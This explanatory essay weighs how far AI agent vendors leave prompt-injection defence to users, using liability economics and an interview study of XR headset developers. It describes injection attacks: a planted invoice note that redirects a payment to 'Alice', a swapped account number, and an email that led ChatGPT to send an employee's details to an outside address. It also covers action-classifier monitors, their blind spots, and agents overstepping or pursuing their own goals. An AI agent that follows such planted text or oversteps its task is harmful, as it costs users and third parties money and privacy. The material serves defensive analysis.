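# Shifting the burden of defence onto users of AI agents

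## What does it mean to leave the defence of an AI agent to its user?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions for a user, such as sending email, buying goods or running code. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform tasks on a user's behalf. Coding agents work in a developer's files, browsing agents open web pages and fill in forms, and office assistants read mail and documents. All of them read material that strangers wrote, and a stranger can plant text in it that steers the agent. Vendors, the companies that build and sell agents, guard against this partly with automatic measures and partly by relying on the user to notice that something is wrong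 and step in.

### The invoice example

An employee asks an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. The assistant reads the invoice to find the amount due and the bank details, but an attacker has added a note telling it to use a different bank account. The assistant prepares a payment to that account and asks the employee to approve it. If the employee approves, the money goes to the attacker.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on an open-source banking assistant. The invoice belonged to a supplier registered as Contoso Ltd. An automated attack tool wrote the planted note, and a script acting as the user asked the assistant to retrieve the invoice and help pay it. In the run described, the assistant chose "Alice" as the payee, filled in a payment method and asked the user to confirm, as its standing instructions required. The script did not reply, so no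 money moved. Zhou and colleagues recorded the attack as unsuccessful because they counted only completed transactions, which suited their aim of comparing attack tools. In a business using such an assistant, however, the user could have completed the same payment, and caused a loss, with one click.

A careful reader might well notice "Alice" where "Contoso Ltd" should be. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes a harder case, in which the planted text replaces only the supplier's account number. To catch that, the employee would have to compare the digits with an earlier record. *A2AS* acknowledges that employees cannot guarantee such checks at scale, but one of the four controls it lists is human confirmation of sensitive values such as bank accounts.

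### How planted text becomes an action

The attack in the invoice is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. It works because a language model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the invoice as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which parts of a request are data, so that the database never treats them as commands. Language models have no such boundary between data and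 commands. Training a model to prefer its instructions over anything in the data, or marking the data as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them, as the writer of the note in the invoice could trick the assistant into paying from the company's account.

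The concern here is indirect injection, where the malicious text sits in a web page, document or tool output and the user is the likely victim. Frontier Model Forum calls it direct injection when the text comes from the user. An indirect injection need not look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception fraudsters use on people. It reproduces an email that poses as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and asks the reader's assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the email worked on ChatGPT half the time. An attack written as ordinary office correspondence is likely to produce an action that looks like ordinary office work, which makes it harder for the user to spot.

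A manipulated action is one the agent takes or proposes because an attacker steered it. The payment to Alice was manipulated from the moment the assistant proposed it, whether or not anyone approved it. Many harmful actions involve no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it oversteps what the user wanted while trying to help, it makes an honest mistake, a prompt injection hijacks it, or the model pursues a goal of its own. When a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, nobody had manipulated the agent. The distinction matters when interpreting test results, because a person or program that is good at spotting blunders may still miss an action that someone designed to look normal.

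### User-side and vendor-side defences

A user-side defence works only if the user notices something and acts, while a vendor-side defence works without the user's attention. The table shows what each would require in the invoice case.

| Defence | Side | What has to happen for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | User | The employee reads the payment details, sees that the account is wrong and refuses |
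| Trust dialog | User | The employee judges, before any work starts, whether the source of the invoices is safe |
| Watching the agent | User | The employee follows each step and stops the agent when it departs from the task |
| Written warning | User | The employee reads the advice, remembers it and keeps the agent away from risky material |
| Model training | Vendor | The vendor trains the model to ignore instructions found in documents |
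| Action classifier | Vendor | The vendor runs a separate model that checks the payment and blocks it |
| Sandbox | Vendor | The vendor runs the agent in an isolated environment with no route to the payment system |
| Limits on access | Vendor | The vendor withholds the power to pay, or allows payments only to accounts already on file |

Confirmation prompts are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found run-time approval in 15 of 21 deployed agent systems. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome's agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a payment or sends a message. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* tells users to review the details and make sure the action "looks correct". The prompt only pauses the agent. The user has to judge whether the action is right from what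 the prompt shows, and the invoice prompt may not show the supplier's old account number.

With a trust dialog, the user makes one judgement at the start, and it covers everything afterwards. In VS Code, a code editor, Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* feature keeps AI agents switched off in an unfamiliar folder until the user marks the folder as trusted. Trusting it also enables the terminal, automated tasks and extensions. Microsoft advises users to leave the restriction on until they have reviewed the project for malicious content, and notes that an agent could pull any file into its context. Taken literally, this advice means the user should check every file before letting the agent help with any of them. The default does favour caution, since new folders now open in restricted mode without a prompt.

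Some vendors ask users to watch the agent as it works. On sensitive sites, OpenAI's agent has a "Watch Mode" that pauses its work if the user moves to another browser tab. This keeps the page on screen but doesn't ensure that the user understands what is happening there. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, the developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that the main defence against prompt injection looked like "expecting the user to carefully watch" the agent at all times. His comment was a first impression based on the launch material, and OpenAI also lists training, monitoring and sandboxing among its protections.

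Written warnings require the most foresight from users. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises users of the company's browsing agent to start with sites they trust, to keep a separate browser profile without access to bank or health accounts, and to stop the task if the agent suddenly visits unexpected sites. It also strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts. An employee who followed that advice would probably not use the agent to pay invoices.

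Of the vendor-side defences, the action classifier comes closest to replacing the user who approves the agent's actions. Anthropic describes one that runs in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each action that reaches it, and a slower check with written reasoning runs only if the filter flags the action. The classifier receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action but not the documents the agent has read, so text planted in them cannot influence it directly. Google has built a similar check into Chrome, where a separate model vets the agent's actions without exposure to untrusted content.

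The invoice example shows a drawback of this design. The classifier can easily spot a mismatch if the user asks the assistant to pay Contoso and it tries to pay Alice, but because it never sees the invoice, it has little to compare a changed account number with. Anthropic acknowledges that when the user has not named a specific item, the classifier cannot tell where the agent got it. A list of approved accounts would catch the change more reliably than either the classifier or a tired employee.

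Such a list limits access, and access limits do not depend on anyone recognising an attack. David C favours them for that reason, and endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's invoice would then have no more power to move money than the stranger has. Sandboxes work on the same principle and have the same drawback, since they remove dangerous functions but also useful ones, including those that sell agents. A browser security specialist at Microsoft, writing personally in text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, points out that an agent cut off from the user's data and credentials cannot book a restaurant, order flowers and send a calendar reminder.

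Products mix defences run by the vendor with defences that depend on the user. Anthropic runs classifiers in its browsing agent that either block a suspicious action or pause it for the user's approval. OpenAI's check on outgoing data similarly either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval. Some limits on access also depend on the user's choice, such as OpenAI's logged-out mode, which keeps the agent out of the user's accounts only if the user selects it. A practical way to sort these protections is to ask whether they would still work if the user were away.

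### Effort, loss and blame

"Burden" can mean the effort of prevention, the loss when prevention fails, or the blame afterwards. In a workplace, these can easily fall on different people. When an agent asks an employee to approve an invoice payment, the employee has to check it. If the payment goes to the wrong account, the employer loses the money and still owes the supplier, unless a bank or insurer covers the loss. The employee may then be blamed for approving the payment.

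Writers on agent security move between these meanings, often without saying so. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses the word to mean effort when it says that permission prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, which "places the review burden on users". Willison also means effort when he calls it "an unfair burden" to delegate security decisions to end-users. Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a "shared responsibility", in which developers should keep working on defences against injection, firms that deploy agents should isolate them and restrict their access, and users should decide what to use them for and which permissions to grant. This division of tasks leaves open who bears the loss when an attack succeeds.

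Anthropic's guidance for its browsing agent has a passage headed "Your responsibility", which tells users "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including purchases and financial transactions. A court might not agree. According to the same guidance, the agent's side panel now starts in a mode where Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. In this product, much of the effort of checking actions has therefore moved from the user to the vendor, although the guidance still holds the user responsible.

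The reverse can also happen. Frontier Model Forum worries that users may ignore or passively click through some approval steps, creating an "illusion of oversight". The user then makes hardly any effort and prevents hardly any loss, but is still on record as having approved.

### The incentive explanation and its premises

Security economics offers one explanation for why vendors would rely on users in this way. A vendor that could prevent manipulated actions cheaply does not bear the losses they cause, so it invests too little in prevention. Instead, it leaves the work to users through prompts, dialogs and warnings, although users are worse placed to do it.

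Four premises have to hold for the explanation to be right:

1. **Users are poor at catching manipulated actions.** If most people refused the altered payment, relying on them would be sensible, and cheap for everyone. Early evidence points the other way: in a test that Anthropic ran, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.
2. **Vendors can prevent manipulated actions more cheaply than users can.** The price includes more than engineering. It also covers legitimate payments that a classifier blocks and useful functions that a sandbox removes.
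3. **Vendors do not bear the loss.** The relevant quantity is the liability share, the fraction of a loss that the vendor ends up bearing through law, refunds or lost reputation. A vendor with a high share would already have good reason to invest.
4. **This is why vendors choose as they do.** Vendors could escape the losses and still rely on users for some other reason. Wang and colleagues argue that product teams settled on human involvement because experience showed it to be more reliable than the automated alternatives. The specialist behind text/plain points to competition: each company fears that a less cautious rival will win the market, and so gives its agents more power than it otherwise might. Either account could be true even if the premises about users, costs and losses all hold.

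## What does security economics say about who should prevent a loss?

The incentive explanation comes from security economics, which studies how incentives affect the protection that people and companies choose. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. As a general rule, he expected problems wherever the party that could protect a system would not suffer if it failed. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics*, a later history of the subject, that many people date the field from this paper.

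Legal scholars had by then spent decades on the related question of who should pay for an accident that more than one party could have prevented. Their answer is also a model for predicting when a vendor will build a defence and when it will leave the work to users.

### Disputed cash machine withdrawals

Anderson's main example concerns bank customers who disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. US banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

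Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), call the British case an apparent moral hazard, meaning that people grow careless when someone else pays for their mistakes. Bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they grew lazy. Anderson and Schneier, in *Economics of Information Security* (2005), blame poor regulation, which let British and Dutch banks pass the cost of fraud on to their customers.

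The spending figures do not fit the simplest version of the incentive explanation, in which a company that escapes the losses invests too little in security. The European banks spent more than the American ones and got less for it. Escaping liability may lead a company to make worse security decisions as well as to spend less, in which case a large security budget at an AI vendor would be weak evidence about its incentives. Alternatively, the European banks may have spent heavily because fraud had already broken out. The countries may also have differed in ways unrelated to the burden of proof. The case illustrates the theory well, but a comparison of four countries is only modest evidence for it.

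The second example in Anderson's paper, digital signature laws, is closer to an AI agent's confirmation prompt. These laws moved the risk of a forged signature from the bank, which built the system and relied on the signature, to the person who had supposedly signed. A click on "approve" leaves a similar record, so in the invoice case the employee would have to explain why an approval in their name should not count as their decision.

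Anderson attributed some of the burden on users to a race for market position rather than to liability. In markets where an early lead tends to last, Anderson considered it perfectly rational to ship a product on Tuesday and "get it right by version 3". The owner of a software platform also needs to attract developers who will write applications for it, and strict security makes their work harder, so the owner arranges for support costs to fall on users. Anderson suggested that public key cryptography appealed to developers partly for this reason, even though it could place "an unreasonable administrative burden" on users.

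### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal side of the theory owes most to Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman writes in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* that the book supplied both the framework and the language of the later debate. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) summarise Calabresi as proposing that accident law, besides doing justice, should minimise the total cost of accidents, including the losses they cause, what both parties spend on preventing them, and the costs of insurance and administration. A precaution that costs more than the losses it prevents raises this total, whoever takes it.

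The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff built a test for liability on this idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), and contrasted it with an older test named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under Hand's test, an injurer is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. In the invoice case, a court applying Hand's test would examine whether the vendor omitted a precaution that was worth its cost. A court looking for the cheapest cost avoider would compare the vendor with the employee and decide which of them could have avoided the loss at lower cost.

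Neither test depends on who made the last mistake. An employee who approves a payment to the wrong account has made an error, but it may still be cheaper for the vendor to prevent such payments than for thousands of employees to check account numbers.

### A model of the vendor's choice

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, uses a model in which an injurer and a victim each decide how much care to take. It carries over to AI agents with a few changes. The vendor chooses a level of care x, which costs c(x), and the user chooses a level of effort y, which costs d(y). The chance of a loss is p(x, y), which falls as either of them does more, and the size of the loss is L. The best outcome for society is the one that minimises

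c(x) + d(y) + p(x, y)L.

The vendor bears only its liability share, s, of any loss. If nothing else moves it, it minimises

c(x) + s·p(x, y)L.

The vendor's sum leaves out the expected loss that falls on others, (1 − s)·p(x, y)L, and all of the user's effort. For society, another dollar of vendor care is worthwhile if it prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. A vendor with a liability share of 0.25 will spend that dollar only if it prevents more than $4 of expected loss. With a share of zero, the vendor spends as little as it can, as Schäfer and Schönenberger also find for an injurer who faces no liability.

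Suppose, purely for illustration, that manipulated actions cause an expected loss of $10 per user a year, for example a one in a hundred chance of losing $1,000. A vendor-side defence costs $3 per user and removes 80% of the loss. Careful checking by the user takes $40 worth of time and removes 15%. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, has argued that advice to users tends to ignore the value of this time.

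| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss left | Total cost | Vendor's cost at s = 0.2 | Vendor's cost at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Vendor only | $3 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $3.40 | $4.00 |
| User only | $40 | $8.50 | $48.50 | $1.70 | $4.25 |
| Both | $43 | $1.70 | $44.70 | $3.34 | $3.85 |

The last row assumes that a careful user catches 15% of whatever gets past the vendor's defence. The total is lowest when the vendor acts alone. Its defence costs $3 and prevents $8 of expected losses, whereas the user's checking costs $40 and prevents $1.50. Checking would be worth its cost only if the expected loss were above about $267 a year. That could be true of a finance director who approves large transfers, but it is unlikely for someone who uses an agent to order groceries.

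If the vendor bears a share s of the liability, the defence costs it $3 and reduces its expected losses by 8s dollars, so it builds the defence when s is above 0.375. At a share of 0.2, the vendor would spend $3 to save $1.60, so it does not build the defence, although everyone together would be $5 better off if it did.

The vendor is less willing to build the defence when users are vigilant. If users already catch 15% of attacks, the defence prevents only $6.80 of further loss, and the vendor has reason to build it only if it is liable for more than about 44% of losses. A vendor therefore has less reason to protect users it believes are careful, whether or not they are.

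A confirmation prompt can also change the vendor's share of liability. A vendor with a share of 0.4 would build the defence, since $3.80 is less than the $4 it would otherwise lose. Suppose it can instead add a prompt at almost no cost, and the record of the user's approval reduces its share to 0.2. Users click through the prompt because it isn't worth spending $40 of time to avoid $1.50 of loss. The vendor's cheapest option is now to rely on the prompt without building the defence, at a cost of $2 a year. The expected loss is still $10, but users now bear $8 of it. The prompt prevents none of this loss, but it removes the vendor's reason to build a defence that would. Whether approvals shift losses this way in practice depends on contracts, refund policies and the law.

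Attackers respond to costs and rewards, but the model leaves this out by treating the chance of an attack as fixed once the vendor and user have chosen how much care to take. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian adds an attacker to a similar model and finds two outcomes. If defence costs less relative to the defender's potential loss than attack costs relative to the attacker's potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from returning. If it costs more, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can while the attacker keeps attacking. A defence that removes 80% of losses in its first year might therefore remove nearly all of them later, or far fewer. Anderson was pessimistic about large systems because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while the defender has to guard against all of them, which better incentives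 would not change.

### Would customers pay for the defence?

The calculation so far assumes that vendors respond only to liability, but they also want to sell their products. With a liability share of zero, the customer bears the whole $10 of expected loss, so a customer who understands this would pay up to $8 for a defence that reduces it to $2. The vendor can build the defence for $3, so any price between $3 and $8 leaves both better off, without action by a court or regulator.

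Shavell shows that this argument is correct when customers can observe how risky each company's product is. They then compare full prices, meaning the purchase price plus the losses they expect to bear. Suppose an agent without the defence costs $100 a year and leaves the customer with $10 in expected losses, for a full price of $110. A rival that builds the defence, charges $103 and reduces those losses to $2 has a full price of $105, so it wins the customers. Competition pushes every vendor towards the right level of care, whatever the liability share. A low share therefore doesn't indicate a problem when the losses fall on well-informed buyers.

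Buyers cannot easily see how secure a product is. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the standard account of what happens in such a market, and it takes used cars as its example. Anderson gives a simple version with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers do not. Buyers might begin by offering the average, $2,000, but only the owners of lemons will sell at that price. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000 and the good cars leave the market.

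In Akerlof's own model, quality varies continuously and the result is more extreme. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. At any price p in that range, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car on offer is then worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. No cars are sold, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

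People do buy AI agents, so the extreme result does not apply, but the milder one may. Anderson and Moore argue that software buyers have no reason to trust vendors' claims about security, and so no reason to pay more for it. The vendor often does not know how secure its product is either, which makes software a harder case than used cars. A customer can tell within a week whether an AI agent writes good emails, but cannot tell an agent that resists attacks from one that nobody has yet attacked, and so sees only that the $103 agent costs $3 more.

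In Shavell's version of this case, customers know the average risk in the market but cannot tell one company's risk from another's. A company that takes more care cannot charge for it, so without liability no company takes any. Customers correctly expect to lose $10 a year and buy fewer agents than they would if the agents were safer. If customers underestimate the risk, companies still take no care, and customers buy too many agents.

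Akerlof lists guarantees, under which the seller bears the risk, among the institutions that help buyers in such markets. A vendor that promised to refund every loss would raise its own liability share to 1. It would then build the defence and add $5 to its price, $3 for the defence and $2 for the refunds it still expected to pay. A customer who expects to lose $10 without the guarantee should accept, but one who expects to lose only $1 will turn it down, because the agent costs $105 with the guarantee and seems to cost $101 without it. Shavell makes this point about warranties in general, finding that the people who most underestimate a risk are the least willing to pay for cover.

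Vendors may also find it hard to insure their guarantees. A flaw in widely used software can affect many customers at once, and insurers dislike losses that happen at the same time. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had transferred software risks to vendors.

Brand names are another of Akerlof's remedies, because they let a disappointed customer stop buying from the company. This works only if the customer connects the loss with the product. Someone who approved the altered payment may well blame the fraudster, or themselves, and renew the subscription.

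Outside evaluation could also help, depending on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure computer systems, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. The later Common Criteria scheme let vendors choose and pay commercial evaluators, and Anderson argued that this encouraged vendors to seek the most lenient one. In the half-dozen or so disputed cases that Anderson had worked on, the scheme had never proved satisfactory.

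Large customers are better able than individuals to compare agents' defences before buying. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees pays $20,000 to test two competing agents and chooses the one with the defence. The test costs $2 per employee, and the chosen agent saves $5 per employee after accounting for its higher price. An individual subscriber could not justify paying for the same test. The market objection is therefore strongest for business products sold to buyers who can run tests and negotiate contracts, and weakest for consumer subscriptions.

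### Harm to people who never bought the agent

Better information helps only buyers. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center (2012), a research centre at George Mason University, illustrates this limit by comparing an art collection with a financial network. If thieves steal the art, only the owner, who decided how well to guard it, bears the loss. An attack on the network can also hurt thousands of consumers who had no say in how well the operator protected it. Advocates of cybersecurity legislation, whose case the brief describes, call this an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others.

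AI agents can harm people other than their users. For example, the attack email that OpenAI tested on ChatGPT could leak the details of an employee who was not the person using the assistant.

Suppose that only $2 of the $10 expected loss falls on the customer, and the other $8 falls on colleagues, clients and strangers. The vendor's $3 defence still reduces the total cost from $10 to $5, but it saves the customer only $1.60 (80% of $2), so even a perfectly informed customer would refuse to pay for it. With these figures, the market fails once third parties bear more than 62.5% of the loss, however much buyers know. User-side defences do even worse. Careful checking would cost the user $40 and save the user 30 cents, with the rest of the benefit going to others.

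Security economists noticed the same problem with computer viruses. In 2000, attackers took over many poorly protected machines and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson reports Varian's comment that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks the traffic came from. These operators could then press their customers to install protection, or supply it themselves as part of the subscription.

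In *Pricing Security*, Camp and Wolfram (2004) treat security vulnerabilities as externalities, as environmental economists treat pollution. They propose a market in vulnerability credits to put a price on insecurity. They acknowledge that pricing is meaningless without payment, but largely leave aside how to collect it. Applying the scheme to AI would also be difficult because a regulator would have to estimate the harm from a flaw before knowing what powers customers had given their agents.

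In the virus case, the careless party was often the computer's owner, which is a reason not to make the vendor bear every loss. A company that gives an agent access to every client file, when the task needs only one, creates a risk for its clients that the vendor may be unable to see or control. The company could be the cheapest cost avoider in that situation.

When victims are strangers to the business, the form of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if its care fell below a standard set by a court. Shavell shows that both can lead to the right level of care. In the example, a strictly liable vendor would charge $105, which includes the $2 of harm that the defence does not prevent. A vendor under a negligence rule would build the defence, escape liability and charge $103.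 Strangers would bear the remaining $2 of harm, and customers would buy more agents than if the price covered all the harm.

### When both parties have to take care

Shavell notes that the idea of a single cheapest cost avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, with one definite precaution. But many defences for AI agents depend on both the vendor and the customer.

According to Varian, a system's reliability can depend on the sum of people's efforts, on the greatest effort or on the smallest. Anderson and Moore illustrate these cases with the defence of a medieval city. In a war of attrition, everyone's effort adds up. If single combat between two champions decides the outcome, only the strongest knight counts. In a siege where each family guards one stretch of wall, the city is only as safe as the stretch held by the laziest family.

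When security depends on the sum of the parties' efforts, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort and the other relies on it. That party can easily be the one with the higher costs. Suppose a user stands to lose $90 and pays $3 for each unit of effort, while the vendor stands to lose $10 and pays $1 for an equally effective unit. The user's ratio of benefit to cost is 30 and the vendor's is 10, so the user makes all the effort, at three times what the vendor would pay. Varian's remedy is to charge the party with the lower costs for the other's losses, which here means making the vendor liable for the user's $90.

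That remedy can fail when protection depends on whichever party makes the least effort. A list of approved bank accounts, one of the better protections in the invoice case, works only if the vendor builds the feature and the customer keeps the list up to date. Suppose the feature costs $3 per user and the upkeep $1, and that together they prevent 80% of a $10 loss, while either one alone prevents none of it. Using the list reduces the total cost from $10 to $6. But if the law makes the vendor refund every loss in full, the customer has no financial reason to maintain the list. Without upkeep the feature is useless, so a vendor that foresees this will not build it.

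Varian concludes that such cases need a negligence rule, with a standard of care for each party. A vendor that failed to provide the list would pay for the $10 loss, so it spends the $3. The customer then bears any remaining loss and spends $1 on upkeep to avoid $8 of it. Shavell shows that strict liability can also work, provided that customers who did not take reasonable care lose their compensation.

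Either way, a court has to decide how much care is reasonable, which requires knowing how the chance of a loss depends on what each party does. It is reasonable to expect a customer to keep a list of suppliers' accounts, which costs $1. Reading every confirmation prompt closely, in the earlier example, costs $40 and prevents $1.50 of loss. If a court made that a condition for compensation, a user would have to spend $40 a year to be covered for an expected loss of $10. Hardly anyone would do so, and the vendor's liability share would fall to near zero.

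## Why do some headset developers leave defence to the wearer?

Economic theory can predict when a company will leave a defence to its users, but not how its developers justify the choice. In *From Perception to Protection*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 23 professionals who build applications for extended reality (XR) headsets, which cover virtual, augmented and mixed reality, about this. Some thought that wearers could deal with one kind of attack themselves.

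### The interviews

Cai and colleagues used LinkedIn to recruit developers who were working in XR and had published at least one XR application. They contacted 412 qualified developers and 23 took part, so people interested in security may be over-represented. Two participants had worked on applications with more than a million downloads, and eight had two years' experience or less.

Each interview lasted about 90 minutes. The researchers presented seven categories of attack, with examples from published research. They asked the developer to rate how practical and how important each category was from 1 to 7, and asked how the developer would prevent it.

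| Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Shoulder surfing | Records the wearer or people nearby without their consent |
| Software side channel | Infers private information, such as typed text, from data the application uses for something else |
| Input | Interferes with the wearer's commands |
| Social | Harasses or deceives people in a shared virtual space |
| Content | Adds malicious virtual content or impersonates someone |
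| Perception | Manipulates what the wearer perceives or remembers |
| Physiology | Causes motion sickness, disorientation or other discomfort |

The developers generally took the attacks seriously, with a median rating of 6 for both importance and practicality. But five of the 23 considered physiology attacks less important because wearers can remove the headset or close their eyes. One said "it's too easy to just take off the headset" and added that nobody was holding the wearer hostage.

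The five developers are a minority, and they build applications, not headsets. They were giving opinions in an interview, and Cai and colleagues did not inspect anyone's code, so a developer who gave physiology attacks a low rating may still have guarded against them.

Reliance on users went somewhat beyond these five. Another developer said of flashing content that could cause seizures on a social platform, "We rely on the users to like deal with this". Fourteen of the 23 wanted better user education and notifications to protect against several kinds of attack. But 13 asked for moderation tools, which would help developers control harmful content and behaviour themselves. These 13 included three of the five who had pointed to the wearer, so those three were not against doing more.

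### Awareness and responsibility

Cai and colleagues offer two explanations for what they heard: gaps in awareness, and diffusion of responsibility, which is the tendency to assume that a problem is someone else's to solve.

Many of the attacks were new to the developers, who on average had never heard of 3.7 of the seven types. Before the demonstration, they recalled an average of 0.9 types, and six people knew of no XR-specific attack. They rated attacks they already knew above unfamiliar ones, with a median of 7 against 6 for importance and 7 against 5 for practicality. They also proposed better defences against the attacks they knew.

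However, lack of awareness doesn't explain the argument about taking off the headset very well. Developers rated the attacks after the researchers had shown them what the attacks were, and even unfamiliar attacks got a median importance rating of 6. By then, the five developers knew what a physiology attack was and had a reason for discounting it.

Diffusion of responsibility is a better explanation, and developers assigned defence to others as well as wearers. On data leaking through a headset's hardware, one developer said developers could do little, and three others thought headset makers and governments were responsible. App stores may not provide the protection that developers leave out. Of the 14 participants who had published on Meta's headset platforms, four said their applications had not gone through a detailed security and privacy review.

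Cai and colleagues think XR is especially prone to this because its attacks cross the boundary between hardware and software, and often look like ordinary faults. If a wearer feels sick, the cause could be an attack, a slow processor or a badly designed scene. In their slides for a February 2026 talk at NDSS, a security conference, they label the argument about removing the headset "Overreliance on user responsibility". They recommend an industry framework that names an owner for each threat, backed by incentives or penalties.

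This explanation and the incentive explanation could both be true. If developers had to pay for wearers' injuries, they would have a strong reason to find out who was responsible for preventing them.

### Cost and small budgets

The developers' comments about money give the incentive explanation some support. Fourteen said the conflict between security and usefulness came from the economics of XR development, where many firms are small. Six wanted the wider industry to provide security experts because they could not afford to hire their own. One wanted to deal with security "sooner rather than later" but said cheaper solutions were essential. Another suggested that companies or policymakers should reward developers who behave more responsibly, which implies that customers do not reward them enough.

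High costs do not prove that incentives are misplaced, though. A small studio might be unable to afford a defence even if it bore every loss itself. The incentive explanation also requires that developers escape the losses, and Cai and colleagues do not report any developer saying that they did. Four developers worried that attacks would drive users away, including the one who said it was easy to take off the headset. A wearer who removes a headset because an application made them ill may never open that application again, so its developer bears part of the loss. If incentives alone explained developers' choices, developers should worry more about attacks that make customers ill than about attacks that customers never notice.

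The study identifies participants by number, which allows a rough check on whether cost lay behind the argument. Three of the five developers who relied on the wearer also raised economic constraints, as did 11 of the other 18, almost the same proportion. Three of the five mentioned needing experts they could not afford, compared with only three of the other 18, which does suggest a link. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, and a developer who did not mention cost in an open-ended interview may still have been short of money.

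### When taking off the headset is enough

For ordinary motion sickness, the five developers have a reasonable case, because the wearer may well be able to prevent it most easily. People differ in what makes them ill, and the wearer feels the symptoms before anyone else could detect them. Taking off the headset takes seconds, whereas limiting movement in the application would restrict everyone who uses it.

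Headset makers also rely on wearers to monitor themselves. Meta's *Safety and warranty guide* for the Quest 3 tells wearers to stop if they feel discomfort. It advises beginners to choose applications that the store rates as comfortable and to start with sessions of at most 30 minutes. *Exergaming With Beat Saber*, a study of the aftereffects of virtual reality, points out that such guidelines depend on wearers assessing their own symptoms, although people absorbed in a game easily lose track of time.

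Taking off the headset ends the exposure, but the symptoms can last longer. *Can Simulator Sickness Be Avoided?*, a research review, describes one experiment in which people with slight symptoms recovered within five minutes, while those with severe symptoms needed more than half an hour. In another, four of 24 people still had fairly mild symptoms after two hours. Neither experiment involved an attacker trying to make people ill. Meta advises anyone with lingering symptoms to avoid activities that require balance or coordination until they recover, so a wearer who reacts promptly could still be unable to drive home.

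The argument is much weaker for seizures. According to Meta, flashes or patterns may cause seizures, blackouts, severe dizziness or twitching in about 1 in 4,000 people, some of whom have no history of epilepsy. A person having a seizure can't be relied on to take off a headset. *Photosensitive epilepsy* (2025), a leaflet from the UK charity Epilepsy Society, advises against closing the eyes because this might create a flicker effect. It recommends covering one eye completely with a hand and turning away from the trigger, but a headset blocks the hand, and its screen turns with the head.

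Removing the headset also works as a defence only when the wearer can easily do without it, as in a game. Cai and colleagues note that armed forces and hospitals are starting to use XR. If a surgeon depends on a headset for guidance, an attacker can disrupt the operation by making the surgeon take it off.

Relying on wearers to stop may also burden women more than men. One developer told Cai and colleagues that physiology attacks affect women disproportionately because much XR testing focuses on men. A developer who tests mainly on men could easily underestimate how often wearers will have to stop.

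### When the wearer does not notice

Taking off the headset protects only a wearer who notices something is wrong. An attack on perception may cause no discomfort to warn them, just as a user feels nothing when an AI agent proposes a manipulated payment. The five developers did not claim that their argument covered such attacks. Meta's guide comes closer to claiming this. It warns that people can hurt themselves by, for example, leaning on a virtual table, and tells them to switch to a view of their surroundings, stop or remove the headset "if you cannot tell which objects are virtual". But someone who is sure the table is real has no reason to follow this advice.

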